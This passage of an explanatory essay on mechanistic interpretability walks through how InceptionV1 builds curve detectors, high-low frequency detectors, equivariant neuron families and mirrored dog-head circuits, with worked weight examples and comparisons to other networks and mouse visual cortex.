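The table compares three versions of a later neuron that detects arches and has five cells along its curve. Each version has a weight of +1 from an early arch detector in every cell. In this example, the early arch detector fires at 1 for an arch and, because of its echo, at 0.2 for a bowl, while an early bowl detector does the reverse. For simplicity, both shapes pass through all five cells. The right-hand columns show the results when higher image contrast doubles all the early activations.

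| | Arch | Bowl | Arch, doubled | Bowl, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation only | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Excitation and a bias of −1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Excitation, and −0.5 per cell from the bowl detector | 4.5 | −1.5 | 9 | −3 |

With excitation alone, the echo carries over to the later neuron. A negative bias suppresses it at ordinary contrast, but the bias is fixed, so the echo returns when the inputs double. Inhibition grows with the excitation, so it works at any contrast. It can also be weak, since the bowl's total falls to zero once the inhibitory weight is 0.2 times the excitatory one, the same ratio as the echo to the main response.

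The behaviour of 3b:379 fits this account, because opposing curves produce its most negative pre-activations. One could test the account directly by setting the inhibitory weights to zero and seeing whether the mixed3b neurons begin to respond to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation.

There is another way to see the same thing, using the analysis of curve neurons by Fel and colleagues. They break the network's representation of curve orientation into harmonics. The first harmonic goes through one cycle in a full turn of the curve, and the second repeats every 180 degrees. According to Fel and colleagues, families of curve neurons that give the same response after half a turn are reading the second harmonic. An echo would then be a sign that a neuron's response contains some of each. If an early detector responds as cos θ + m · cos 2θ, where *m* is the amount of the second harmonic,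 then subtracting the response of the detector for the opposite orientation gives

(cos θ + m · cos 2θ) − (−cos θ + m · cos 2θ) = 2 cos θ

The subtraction cancels the part of the tuning curve that repeats every half turn and doubles the part that distinguishes arches from bowls. Real tuning curves have more than two harmonics, but the subtraction removes every even one. When inhibition is weaker than excitation, the even harmonics shrink without vanishing, and the ReLU has to remove what is left.

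### Why curve neurons also respond to perpendicular lines

Images optimized for a curve neuron show small lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, on both the inside and the outside, like the teeth of a comb. The group called this "combing". It also occurs for lines and most shapes made of lines, and in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. It faintly resembles a finding in biology. When researchers searched for the images that most excited one neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, a circle with lines protruding from it was among the best.

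Part of the immediate cause is known. Combed edges in conv2d2 are among the inputs from which the later curve detectors are made, and they pass the preference on. Why training should produce the preference at all is much less clear, and the group had no favourite among the explanations on offer:

- Many curves in the modern world really do have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
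- The same neurons might help to detect fur in some contexts.
- A curve stands out more if its surroundings run in a different direction, and perpendicular lines may provide a stronger contrast than a plain background.
- Combing might be a side effect of a cheap way to build curve detectors.

The side-effect explanation is the most interesting for reading weights because it concerns the wiring. A curve detector must avoid firing at a patch of parallel stripes, so lines running alongside the curve should inhibit it. A direct negative weight from those lines would do this, but the inhibition would grow without limit as the stripes got stronger. An indirect connection can limit it. In conv2d1, edge detectors are inhibited by lines perpendicular to their own direction. Suppose the curve neuron has a positive weight from Q, a detector for edges at right angles to the curve. Lines parallel to the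 curve silence Q, so the curve neuron loses Q's contribution. If Q was adding 2, the stripes can take away at most 2, since Q's activation can't fall below zero. This wiring produces combing as a side effect, because Q excites the curve neuron when perpendicular lines appear.

The Places365 models are slight evidence against the fur explanation, since the emphasis on dogs is specific to ImageNet. They provide little evidence about wheels and clocks, which also appear in photographs of scenes. One could test whether the preference is useful or a side effect by removing the positive weights from perpendicular edges and seeing whether the recognition of wheels and fur or the rejection of stripes gets worse.

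### Writing the weights by hand

If the account of curve detection is right, somebody should be able to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits*, using a network with no trained weights. Olah made the original version, and Cammarata expanded it for the article.

In his slides on circuits, Olah calls the network a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program from a description of how it works without copying its code. The network has hundreds of neurons in five layers, as many layers as InceptionV1 has from conv2d0 to mixed3b. He wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights. According to a summary from the time, the network has around 50,000 parameters, and he chose their values without looking at the original network.

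The design follows the construction described above. Gabor filters feed rudimentary line detectors, which feed proper lines and early curves, and those feed the final curve detectors. At every stage, a neuron has positive weights from earlier neurons whose shapes run along the tangent of its own. Each family consists of rotated copies of the same neuron, so a short program can fill in this many weights by rotating one pattern for each pair of families.

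Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of neurons on the same drawn curves, over a range of radii and orientations. They report that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across that range. Feature visualization also gives similar pictures for both.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical discussion of how to explain neural networks, takes this match as a sign that the researchers successfully divided up this part of InceptionV1 and accurately described how the circuit is organized. That seems a little too generous, because two networks can behave alike but compute differently. For example, the bar detector connected directly to L and R gave the same outputs as the one with a two-channel bottleneck in front of it, although their weights were different. Evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses the tangent rule has to come from the maps of its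 own weights.

The hand-written network does show that the rule is sufficient. Someone can describe an algorithm in words and leave out a crucial step without noticing, but a program missing that step won't work. The match also shows that a network can respond selectively to plain curves without the many small weights whose role in InceptionV1 the researchers didn't understand.

Plain curves are a narrow test, though. According to the same summary, the hand-written detectors don't handle colours and textures as well as the originals do. The credits of *Curve Circuits* suggest what is missing. They mention Cammarata's work on how the natural shape neurons incorporate more sophisticated texture and surface-appearance neurons at each layer. A curve detector that works on photographs has to find the rim of a brown cup on a brown table, and the replacement lacks the part of the network that makes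 this possible. Some of the small weights may well belong to that part.

The match is also stronger evidence for the tangent rule if the rule gave the right responses almost immediately. Olah and Cammarata knew from their experiments how the finished neurons ought to respond, and if they adjusted the weights repeatedly until the responses agreed, a somewhat wrong rule might have passed too. Even so, an adjusted network that matches is much less likely to arise by luck than a plausible story about a few large weights.

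### Curve detectors in other networks

In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says his group found curve detectors in every vision model they looked at. This is evidence about what the neurons respond to, but other networks may build their curve detectors differently.

In an equivariant family of neurons, rotating the image has the same effect as switching between the neurons. To study this, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 and built the symmetry into it. Half of its neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies, and the other half had to respond the same way at every rotation. They made no effort to tune the model and its accuracy was very poor, but its version of mixed3b still contained curve detectors and several other families familiar from InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful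 prediction. If researchers had only imagined the rotated families in InceptionV1, there would be no particular reason for a network built from rotated copies to learn the same ones.

*Pruning* makes it possible to compare constructions without drawing maps. It removes the weights that matter least to a neuron's responses on a chosen set of images, leaving the part of the network that handles those images. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applies it to a neuron labelled conv4:53 in a different convolutional network, using drawings of 90-degree arcs at various sizes and rotations. The neuron's responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, whereas its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on shared weights. The curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer are similar in that each orientation has its own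 neuron, which tolerates a wide range of radii.

Vision transformers are a harder test of whether the construction is general. They cut an image into patches that exchange information through a mechanism called attention, instead of sliding one window of weights across the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a feature in such a network that detects the upper half of a curve. Line detectors combine into a simpler curve detector in the layer before, and that detector combines with more line detectors to produce the final one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in the same order. However, the units here are features rather than single neurons, and the analysis traces which earlier features contribute to a later one. There is no 5x5 map of weights in which a positive band could follow the curve.

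## How are high-low frequency detectors built, and what did the weights settle?

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, one layer before the finished curve detectors, respond to boundaries between fine texture on one side and smoother texture on the other. Schubert, Voss and their co-workers named them high-low frequency detectors. Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness alternates across an image, so the bristles of a brush have a high frequency and an out-of-focus wall has a low one.

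Curve detectors were a safe choice of subject, in part because biologists had already found curve-sensitive cells in animals. Nobody had been looking for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to changes in texture, and the group found them while going through InceptionV1's early layers systematically. This makes them a useful test of whether researchers can read weights for features they had not already imagined. If researchers could not, they would miss much of what a network computes.

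### What the fifteen neurons respond to

Feature visualizations of all fifteen show a busy pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. For 3a:136, the group also optimized a batch of images to differ from one another, and every image still showed the contrast in frequency.

Many of the photographs that most excite 3a:136 show a textured object, such as a microphone's grille or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in focus against a blurred background. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. So the neurons respond to a change in frequency even where no object ends, which is why *High-Low Frequency Detectors* distinguishes them from boundary detectors.

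For controlled tests, the group drew images whose two halves differed in frequency, varying the direction of the change and the ratio between the two frequencies. They varied the ratio partly as a safeguard, because nobody knew how large a difference the neurons needed, and a preference for one direction would be less convincing if it appeared at only one ratio. Each neuron responded over a limited range of directions, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees. They need the full range because rotating an image by 180 degrees swaps its high- and low-frequency sides, which makes a different stimulus.

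### Two accounts of their orientation

A neuron that responds to fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right has an orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes two ways the network could produce this orientation.

The first explanation is that conv2d2 already contains neurons that respond to oriented changes in frequency, and that mixed3a refines them. At the extreme, a mixed3a neuron would copy one of these neurons. A milder version would resemble the curve circuit, in which early curve detectors feed later ones with similar orientations. The group calls this "equivariant to equivariant" because the inputs already come in rotated versions.

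On the second account, conv2d2 instead has unoriented detectors, some for fine texture and others for smooth texture. The mixed3a neuron gets its orientation from where in its receptive field it uses each kind. This pattern is called "invariant to equivariant".

Both accounts predict the same responses in mixed3a, so more experiments on those fifteen neurons could not distinguish them. Searching conv2d2 for oriented precursors would help only a little, because finding one would not show that the mixed3a neurons rely on it. But the two accounts predict quite different weights from conv2d2. If an input already responds to the whole transition, its weights should form a positive stripe along the line where the two textures meet, and detectors with different orientations should use different inputs. If the inputs have no orientation, all the detectors should use the same ones, with each input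 having positive weights on one side of the window and negative weights on the other.

### The same inputs in different arrangements

Most of the strong weights into 3a:110 come from two sets of conv2d2 neurons. One set excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, while the other does the reverse. The other detectors show the same division along different directions.

The two sets contain the same conv2d2 neurons for each detector, and only their arrangement changes. This observation is decisive, and it matches what the second account predicts. One set seems to respond to generally fine textures and the other to generally smooth ones. The article illustrates the pattern with eight of the neurons, including conv2d2:119 and conv2d2:89, and their weights to 3a:110, 3a:136 and 3a:112.

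To check the division, the researchers applied one-sided NMF, which groups input channels that share a spatial pattern. Feature visualization produced a generic high-frequency image for one of the two groups, the "HF-factor", and a low-frequency image for the other, the "LF-factor". No single neuron dominates either group. The five largest memberships range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor. The researchers also factorized the expanded weights from conv2d1, one layer further back, and again found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor.

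Each of the two groups has a recognizable meaning, and the same pair is used by several detectors. This is better evidence than the existence of two groups, which proves little on its own because a factorization into two parts returns two parts whatever the data.

The spatial patterns of the two factors are also very nearly mirror images in sign. Where the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it, and the other way round. If we treat the mirror as exact, the weight from conv2d2 neuron *i* at offset *d* to the detector with orientation β is roughly

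W[d, i, β] ≈ (h_i − l_i) · s(d, β)

Here h_i and l_i are the neuron's memberships in the two factors, and s(d, β) is positive on the side where the detector responds to fine texture and negative on the other. The corresponding formula for curves also had to include the input's orientation. The inputs here have no orientation, so rotating the detector only rotates s. Olah and colleagues think this is probably the simplest kind of circuit that produces a rotated family.

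Adding up the inputs gives the pre-activation:

z_β(p) ≈ b + Σ_d s(d, β) · [H(p + d) − L(p + d)]

H and L are the total activations of the two groups, with each neuron weighted by its membership. The quantity in brackets is high where the image is fine and low where it is smooth, so it forms a map of texture. The detector responds to a step in that map, as an ordinary edge detector responds to a step in brightness. Schubert and colleagues noticed a hint of this in the weights, where each column follows a 1-2-1 pattern that reminded them of the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector from image processing.

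An invented detector with Sobel weights shows how unoriented inputs can produce an oriented response. Let s be

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | +1 | 0 | −1 |

and let H − L be +1 on fine texture, −1 on smooth texture and 0 on a blank area that activates neither group. With a bias of −5, the detector gives:

| Patch | Weighted sum | Output |
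|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 8 | 3 |
| The same boundary tilted by 45 degrees, with the cells it crosses counted as 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Fine on the left, blank on the right | 4 | 0 |
| Fine above, smooth below | 0 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere, or smooth everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | −8 | 0 |

The output falls as the boundary tilts, although no input responds to tilt. The example also gives a reason to use both factors. With the high-frequency inputs alone, the first and third patches would both give a sum of 4, so the detector could not distinguish a change of texture from a texture that stops at a blank area.

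### Do the factors detect frequency?

The feature visualizations of the factors could have shown two particular textures rather than fine and smooth texture in general, so Voss measured how the factors respond to synthetic images. Each image contained a single frequency because a factor has no preferred boundary. She varied the frequency and rotated the pattern.

The responses depended on frequency and varied little with rotation. Averaged over all rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, which supports their names. The small effect of rotation supports the claim that the inputs are unoriented, since an orientation preference should have made the responses change as the pattern turned.

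But the test of orientation was somewhat lenient, because its patterns combined cosine waves at right angles and so contained stripes running in two directions at every rotation. A factor that responded mainly to stripes in one direction could therefore respond at more rotations than it would with a single set of stripes. I doubt that this would overturn the conclusion, because the same inputs serve detectors of different orientations, but using a single set of stripes would have been a stricter test.

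The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why the fine side of the finished detectors' feature visualizations contains only those colours. The inputs suggest that colour is a minor preference of the neurons that detect fine texture, though someone naming the detectors from the visualizations alone might have thought it was part of the feature.

### An input with an orientation of its own

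The neuron conv2d2:181 doesn't fit neatly into either factor. It detects texture contrasts and already seems to have spatial structure, which makes it the kind of precursor the first account requires. It also has weights to one of the fifteen detectors, 3a:70.

The weights from conv2d2:181 to 3a:70 are positive on one side and negative on the other, like those from the rest of the high-frequency group, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. If 3a:70 used conv2d2:181 for its orientation, the weights should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Schubert and colleagues suggest that conv2d2:181 responds more strongly to high frequencies despite its structure, which would let 3a:70 use it as another detector of fine texture.

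Judged by its responses alone, conv2d2:181 looks like evidence for the first account, but its connection to 3a:70 mostly follows the second. The explanation for that connection is still a guess, which one could check by measuring the frequency tuning of conv2d2:181 alone. The weights show where most of the orientation comes from, though the slight positive bias leaves room for a minor oriented input of the first kind.

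### Could the bottleneck have produced the two factors?

The weights from conv2d2 to these detectors are expanded weights that run through a bottleneck, which combines channels before a 3x3 convolution arranges the combinations in space. A factorization has nearly the same form, since it groups channels and gives each group a spatial pattern. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors may be so clear partly because the architecture already separates the weights this way.

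The bottleneck doesn't limit the expanded weights to two independent groups. In the design by Szegedy and colleagues, it keeps 96 channels, which leaves room for many more. But it may encourage several detectors to share the same few combinations of inputs. If so, the sharing would still be a real property of InceptionV1, but it would be less clear that networks whose design doesn't favour sharing build these detectors the same way.

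The group replied that similar factors appear in networks without this bottleneck. They factorized the weights of the corresponding detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each network gave one clearly high-frequency and one clearly low-frequency factor, and the spatial patterns were again close to symmetric. AlexNet is the most convincing case because it has no 1x1 convolutions. The bottleneck may well make the result tidier in InceptionV1, but it can't be the whole explanation.

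### How widespread the detectors are

The detectors themselves appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 as individual neurons, so the group did not have to construct them from combinations. Each network has a family that covers the full circle, although the exact orientations differ. The layers are also at similar depths, counted as the layer's index divided by the number of layers:

| Network | Depth |
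|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | about 33% |
| InceptionV4 | about 33% |
| AlexNet | about 29% |
| ResNetV2-50 | about 29% |

The agreement is a little less remarkable for AlexNet than it looks, because the network has only eight layers with weights. The neighbouring layers are more than ten percentage points away, and 29% is the nearest available value to 33%.

The training images seem to matter less than one might expect. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places has candidate detectors for three directions of change. Schubert and colleagues expect such detectors to form with most practical datasets, though they accept that someone could invent a dataset that wouldn't produce them. Blur is a common cue in photographs because a lens can't focus on everything at once, and the same cue gives a sense of depth in virtual reality.

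The factorizations show a similar arrangement of weights in networks with quite different designs, so they are stronger evidence of how the detectors are built than the presence of the detectors is.

### What the next layer does with them

Mixed3b uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to help find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the strongest weights from the whole family of these detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some sort. Others detect bumps, divots, lines, curves or textures, and one responds to an hourglass shape.

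A change in texture is only one sign that an object has ended. The vertical boundary detector 3b:345 also receives excitation from edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and neurons that respond to the ends of lines. Combining these cues helps with the watermark problem, because a change in frequency without any other cue is weaker evidence of a boundary.

Boundary detectors mostly ignore which side is fine. A hummingbird may be on the left or the right of its blurred background, and the edge of its body is a boundary either way. Accordingly, 3b:345 has strong positive weights from the detectors for both directions of change across a vertical line. The complex Gabor neurons in conv2d1 ignore which side of an edge is dark in the same way. (Drawing on both directions also makes the expanded weights from conv2d2 to 3b:345 cancel, as *Visualizing Weights* points out, even though the texture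 neurons in conv2d2 do affect it.)

The weights from the high-low detectors to 3b:345 form a vertical line of positive values, which was missing from the weights between conv2d2:181 and 3a:70. The line appears here because these inputs, unlike conv2d2:181, have an orientation, and 3b:345 depends on them firing at each point along the boundary. Finding the two patterns in successive layers makes it more plausible that weight maps can be used to distinguish the two accounts.

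The neuron 3b:314, which detects a double boundary, also uses inhibition. It has strong negative weights from high-low frequency detectors in places and directions where the object should continue without a break, so a boundary there reduces its activation.

### A partial match in the mouse

The strongest biological parallel comes from the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons while awake mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response and used it to generate twenty images per neuron that differed as much as possible while still strongly exciting the neuron. They then showed such images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the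 images produced on average 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

For many neurons, the twenty images varied in one part of the receptive field and stayed the same in another. The variable part could contain any crop from a suitable texture, while the fixed part needed a particular pattern in a particular place. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the variable part had the higher spatial frequency. Ding and colleagues write that this frequency difference closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that both detect boundaries.

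They tested that suggestion by replacing the birds and backgrounds in a set of photographs with striped patterns, keeping the birds' outlines. Almost every neuron responded most to a patch containing a boundary. The two sides of the best patch differed only in frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in stripe orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. These boundary tests were simulations run on the predictive network, although the experiments in living mice did confirm that the generated images excite the neurons.

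The resemblance is real but not as close as the comparison makes it seem. The two factors have nearly symmetric roles in InceptionV1, while in the mouse the fine side tolerates shifts but the smooth side needs a fixed pattern. One could test for the same asymmetry in InceptionV1 by shifting the texture on each side of an image separately and measuring how far the response falls.

The mouse property is also a mild tendency in most neurons, whereas InceptionV1 has fifteen specialized channels among the 256 in mixed3a. When Ding and colleagues filled one part of the receptive field with natural textures of different frequencies, the median correlation between frequency and predicted response was only 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. An earlier version of the paper, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested in its abstract that universal visual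 representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract omits this claim, and the omission seems sensible.

The mouse neurons match InceptionV1's detectors in how they respond, but the match does not extend to how they are built, which is what matters most for reading weights. Ding and colleagues did examine some wiring, using recordings from a mouse's visual cortex combined with electron microscope images of the connections between its neurons. Across 706 connected pairs with 19 sending neurons, they found that receiving neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that send to them. Showing that the mouse builds its neurons as InceptionV1 does would require identifying many of the inputs to a single neuron and finding detectors of fine and smooth texture acting on opposite sides of its receptive field. Ding and colleagues expect that more complete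 wiring reconstructions will let researchers study how several inputs jointly produce the two-part response.

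## Which weight patterns recur, and what explains them?

The weight maps into curve detectors rotate with the detector's orientation, as do those into high-low frequency detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* collects many more examples from InceptionV1, and Olah and colleagues report seeing at least some in every model trained on natural images that they studied. Members of a family of such neurons may also differ in hue, size or the direction they face. In the last layers of many networks, the weights form horizontal stripes, which have a different origin.

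### One rule for a whole family

Let *a* be a neuron in one layer and *b* a neuron in the next, and let T be a transformation such as a quarter turn. T(*a*) is the neuron that detects the turned version of what *a* detects, and T(*d*) is the place where offset *d* ends up after the turn. The weights then satisfy, at least roughly,

W[T(d), T(a), T(b)] = W[d, a, b]

If a vertical-line detector excites *b* from the cell to its right, the rule implies that, after a clockwise quarter turn, a horizontal-line detector excites T(*b*) from the cell below.

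Convolution enforces this equality for shifts. A fully connected network trained on images learns copies of the same edge filters at different positions, and convolution removes the need for those copies. InceptionV1's design doesn't enforce the equality for rotations or hues, so its rotated and recoloured copies must come from training.

The rule lets a researcher who understands one neuron explain related neurons. Ten early and ten later curve detectors, evenly spaced in orientation, have 100 maps between them. If the rule held exactly, only ten would be distinct, one for each relative angle. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function pasted in many places in a program, which a reader has to understand only once.

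Families also differ in how far a pattern must turn before it looks the same again. A curve must make a full turn, a line half a turn, and the hatched textures that some neurons detect only a quarter. Colour contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and angle. Rotating a detector for green on the left and purple on the right by 180 degrees gives one for purple on the left and green on the right. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel gives the same detector, so a family with eight angles and six hues would have 24 distinct members instead of 48.

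In practice the match is never perfect, partly because a square window maps onto itself only under quarter turns and reflections, so any other rotation is approximate. A family may also lack a member, or one neuron may have a connection that the others in its family don't.

These departures are useful to someone reading weights. If nine maps rotate as expected and the tenth doesn't, the tenth neuron may be mislabeled, or its expected input may not exist as a single neuron. Neuron 3b:359 shows how the second case can arise. It responds to curves at two very different orientations, whereas a regular member of the curve family responds to one. A sparse autoencoder in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* split it mainly into two single-curve features, which are regular members of the family, and one double-curve feature. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty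 on activity, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, so the double-curve feature was probably a failure of the autoencoder.

But an odd map can also be a real exception. Olah and colleagues warn that treating a neuron as just another copy could leave gaps in our understanding of it.

### Finding families automatically

Researchers found the families in InceptionV1 by going through its neurons by hand. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search in the layer mixed3b. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several sets of activations at once. Gorton's version takes the activations at one point of an image and predicts the activations at the corresponding point in 32 versions of the image, which are sixteen rotations, each with and without a reflection.

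Each learned feature therefore comes with 32 blocks of numbers, one per version. To compare two features, Gorton shifts one feature's blocks through all 32 transformations and keeps the highest similarity, so features that are rotated copies of each other count as nearly identical. The resulting clusters largely agree with the families that people had found by hand. Comparing a feature's own blocks with each other also shows how far it must rotate before it matches itself, which was 360 degrees for curve features and 180 for a line feature.

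Gorton reports that an ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families less clearly. However, Gorton compared its features by plain similarity, without shifting them to line up rotated copies, so some of the improvement may come from the measure. The method also groups features by their activations, so a separate check is still needed to show whether the weights between two families follow the rule.

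### How families connect

The simplest connections have a family on only one side. High-low frequency detectors are an example, because their inputs detect fine or smooth texture at any angle. If rotating an input *a* leaves it unchanged (T(*a*) = *a*), the rule implies that the weight maps from *a* to the members of the output family are rotated copies of one another.

InceptionV1 combines a group of inputs for colour in general with a group for black and white in this way to detect "black and white on one side, colour on the other". Neurons that detect mirror images of each other are built similarly. For example, one neuron detects a person to the left of an animal, and another detects a person to the right of one. Human detectors excite each neuron on the side where it detects the person and inhibit it on the other side, while detectors of other things, mainly dogs, do the opposite.

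The same pattern can run backwards and turn an oriented family into a neuron with no orientation. Several green-purple contrast detectors combine into a centre-surround neuron, which responds to green in the middle with purple around it. An invented version needs only four inputs and the four cells next to the centre:

| Input fires where green is | Cell to the left | Cell to the right | Cell above | Cell below |
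|---|---|---|---|---|
| left of purple | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| right of purple | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| above purple | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| below purple | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

At the right-hand edge of a green spot, green lies to the left of purple, which is why the first input has its positive weight in the cell to the right. With a bias of −2, the neuron gives:

| Patch | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
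| Green spot on purple | 4 | 2 |
| Purple spot on green | −4 | 0 |
| A straight edge through the right-hand cell, green on its left | 1 | 0 |
| A straight vertical edge through the centre | 0 | 0 |

Turning the green spot by 90 degrees changes which input fires in which cell, but the sum stays at 4. Reversing every sign would give a neuron that detects purple spots on green. Here many inputs have differently rotated maps to one output, whereas in the frequency detectors one input has differently rotated maps to many outputs, so Olah and colleagues describe the two weight patterns as transposes of each other.

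InceptionV1 often makes a family of neurons that detect the same feature at different orientations, then uses it almost immediately to build neurons without an orientation. For instance, detectors of black and white beside colour feed neurons that detect a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, and neurons that detect the reverse. Early edge detectors feed both a small-circle detector, which uses edges at right angles to the lines running out from its centre, and a detector of diverging lines, which uses edges parallel to those lines. The network also builds circles from curves at different scales. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in an early layer, and large ones feed a large circle detector in a later layer.

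When both layers contain families, the weight between two neurons depends on how they are related. This is true of early and late curve detectors, and of two layers of centre-surround neurons with different hues. In the hue example, inputs with a neuron's own hue excite it, inputs with slightly different hues tend to inhibit it, and inputs with very different hues have weights close to zero. In earlier layers, the inhibition comes from very different hues instead. Olah and colleagues suggest that the network has already separated very different hues by the later layers, so inhibition there can concentrate on hues that are easy to confuse.

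Colour contrast detectors also help to build line detectors. A difference in colour between the two sides of a line is evidence that the line is there, so a horizontal line detector has positive weights from contrasts across the line and negative weights from contrasts at right angles to those. The circuit's output therefore depends on the line's orientation but not on the particular hues.

The rule makes a further prediction here. A line looks the same after half a turn, so if T is a half turn then T(*b*) = *b*, and

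W[−d, T(a), b] = W[d, a, b]

If *a* detects green above purple, T(*a*) detects purple above green. The two must therefore have the same weights to a horizontal line detector, with the map turned upside down. A researcher who found that only one of them excited the detector would have reason to doubt that it was simply a line detector. (It might, for instance, prefer the upper edge of green objects.)

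Olah and colleagues chose the hue neurons, like the curves, for their simple weights. Other neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The displays show that these patterns exist, but not how common they are in each layer.

### Dog heads that face left and right

In InceptionV1's middle layers, mirrored pairs largely replace rotated families. The best-known example is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. *Zoom In* describes two parallel pathways through three of those layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The detectors in one pathway are mirror images of those in the other.

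The two pathways inhibit each other at every step, which sharpens the difference between them. Both then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The network thus detects the two cases separately and then responds to either, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases."

Because of the inhibition, the circuit isn't a plain OR. In a simplified version, let *l* and *r* be the evidence at one place for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, the final neuron receives

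max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l) = |l − r|

Evidence of 1 for only one direction gives an output of 1, but evidence of 1 for both gives 0. This resembles an exclusive OR (XOR), and Olah and colleagues say the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. It is less strict, partly because eyes, snouts and other parts of a head also influence the later detectors through more direct routes.

The maps show where each part should be. Some neurons in the pathways detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side. At the final step, the positive weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions so that the snouts of both can meet at the same point, which would be unnecessary if the neuron added up heads indiscriminately.

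Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this solution, because the network could have used an easier one. It could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and a snout in roughly the same place, which would also have worked for both directions. The optimized image for the final neuron wouldn't have shown which method the network uses, since the image for a neuron that responds to several poses can have impossible geometry under either method. The separate pathways and the positions of their weights are much better evidence.

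If the circuit's two pathways handle different directions, removing a detector from one of them should mainly harm the recognition of animals facing that way. Olah's slides on circuits report that dropping the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This result matches the prediction made from the weights, and it is evidence that the network's final classification depends on the detector.

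The slides give no numbers and no result for left-facing animals, so the network might just have become worse at recognizing all animals after losing a useful neuron. A natural test would be to show the damaged network each photograph and its mirror image, then repeat this with the left-facing detector removed instead. If the account is right, the errors should shift from right-facing animals to left-facing ones.

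### A network with the rotations built in

The network that Olah and colleagues trained with sixteen enforced rotations approaches symmetry from the other direction. Besides curve detectors, its version of mixed3b contained counterparts of these large families from InceptionV1:

- boundary detectors
- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves sticking out
- oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular direction

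The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the only evidence is which features the network copied. The comparison doesn't show that the two networks build each family from the same inputs.

### Must a symmetric network have symmetric layers?

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a left-right flip, so a good classifier should give the same answer to both images. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) shows that a network can have this symmetry without every layer being symmetric.

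A network can be symmetric even when its hidden neurons are not. A simple example is a network with two inputs, which should be interchangeable, and one hidden neuron. The neuron receives only the first input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the output is always zero and swapping the inputs makes no difference. In this case, setting the incoming weight to zero makes the neuron symmetric too.

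A small network may also do better without symmetric layers. Suppose a network has to compute |x| with a single hidden neuron. If its layers must treat x and −x alike, the neuron can't use its input, and the network outputs zero. An asymmetric neuron that computes max(0, x) is right whenever x is positive, so it halves the average error if positive and negative inputs are equally common. With two hidden neurons, a symmetric network can compute |x| exactly, since one neuron can compute max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x).

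In a more realistic case, every picture of some class contains both a shape and its mirror image, so a network needs to detect only one of them. Its outputs on those pictures are then symmetric even though its weights aren't. Bökman and Kahl mention elephant skin, whose texture often occurs in several orientations within one photograph. A missing mirrored twin among the weights therefore isn't always a sign of a mistake.

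Despite these counterexamples, Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on flip-symmetric images end up with nearly symmetric layers. Their argument starts with an ordinary network and a copy whose initial filters are all flipped. If the copy trains on flipped versions of the same images in the same order, it remains a mirror image of the original, although some pooling steps break this slightly at the edges. Both training runs are equally likely.

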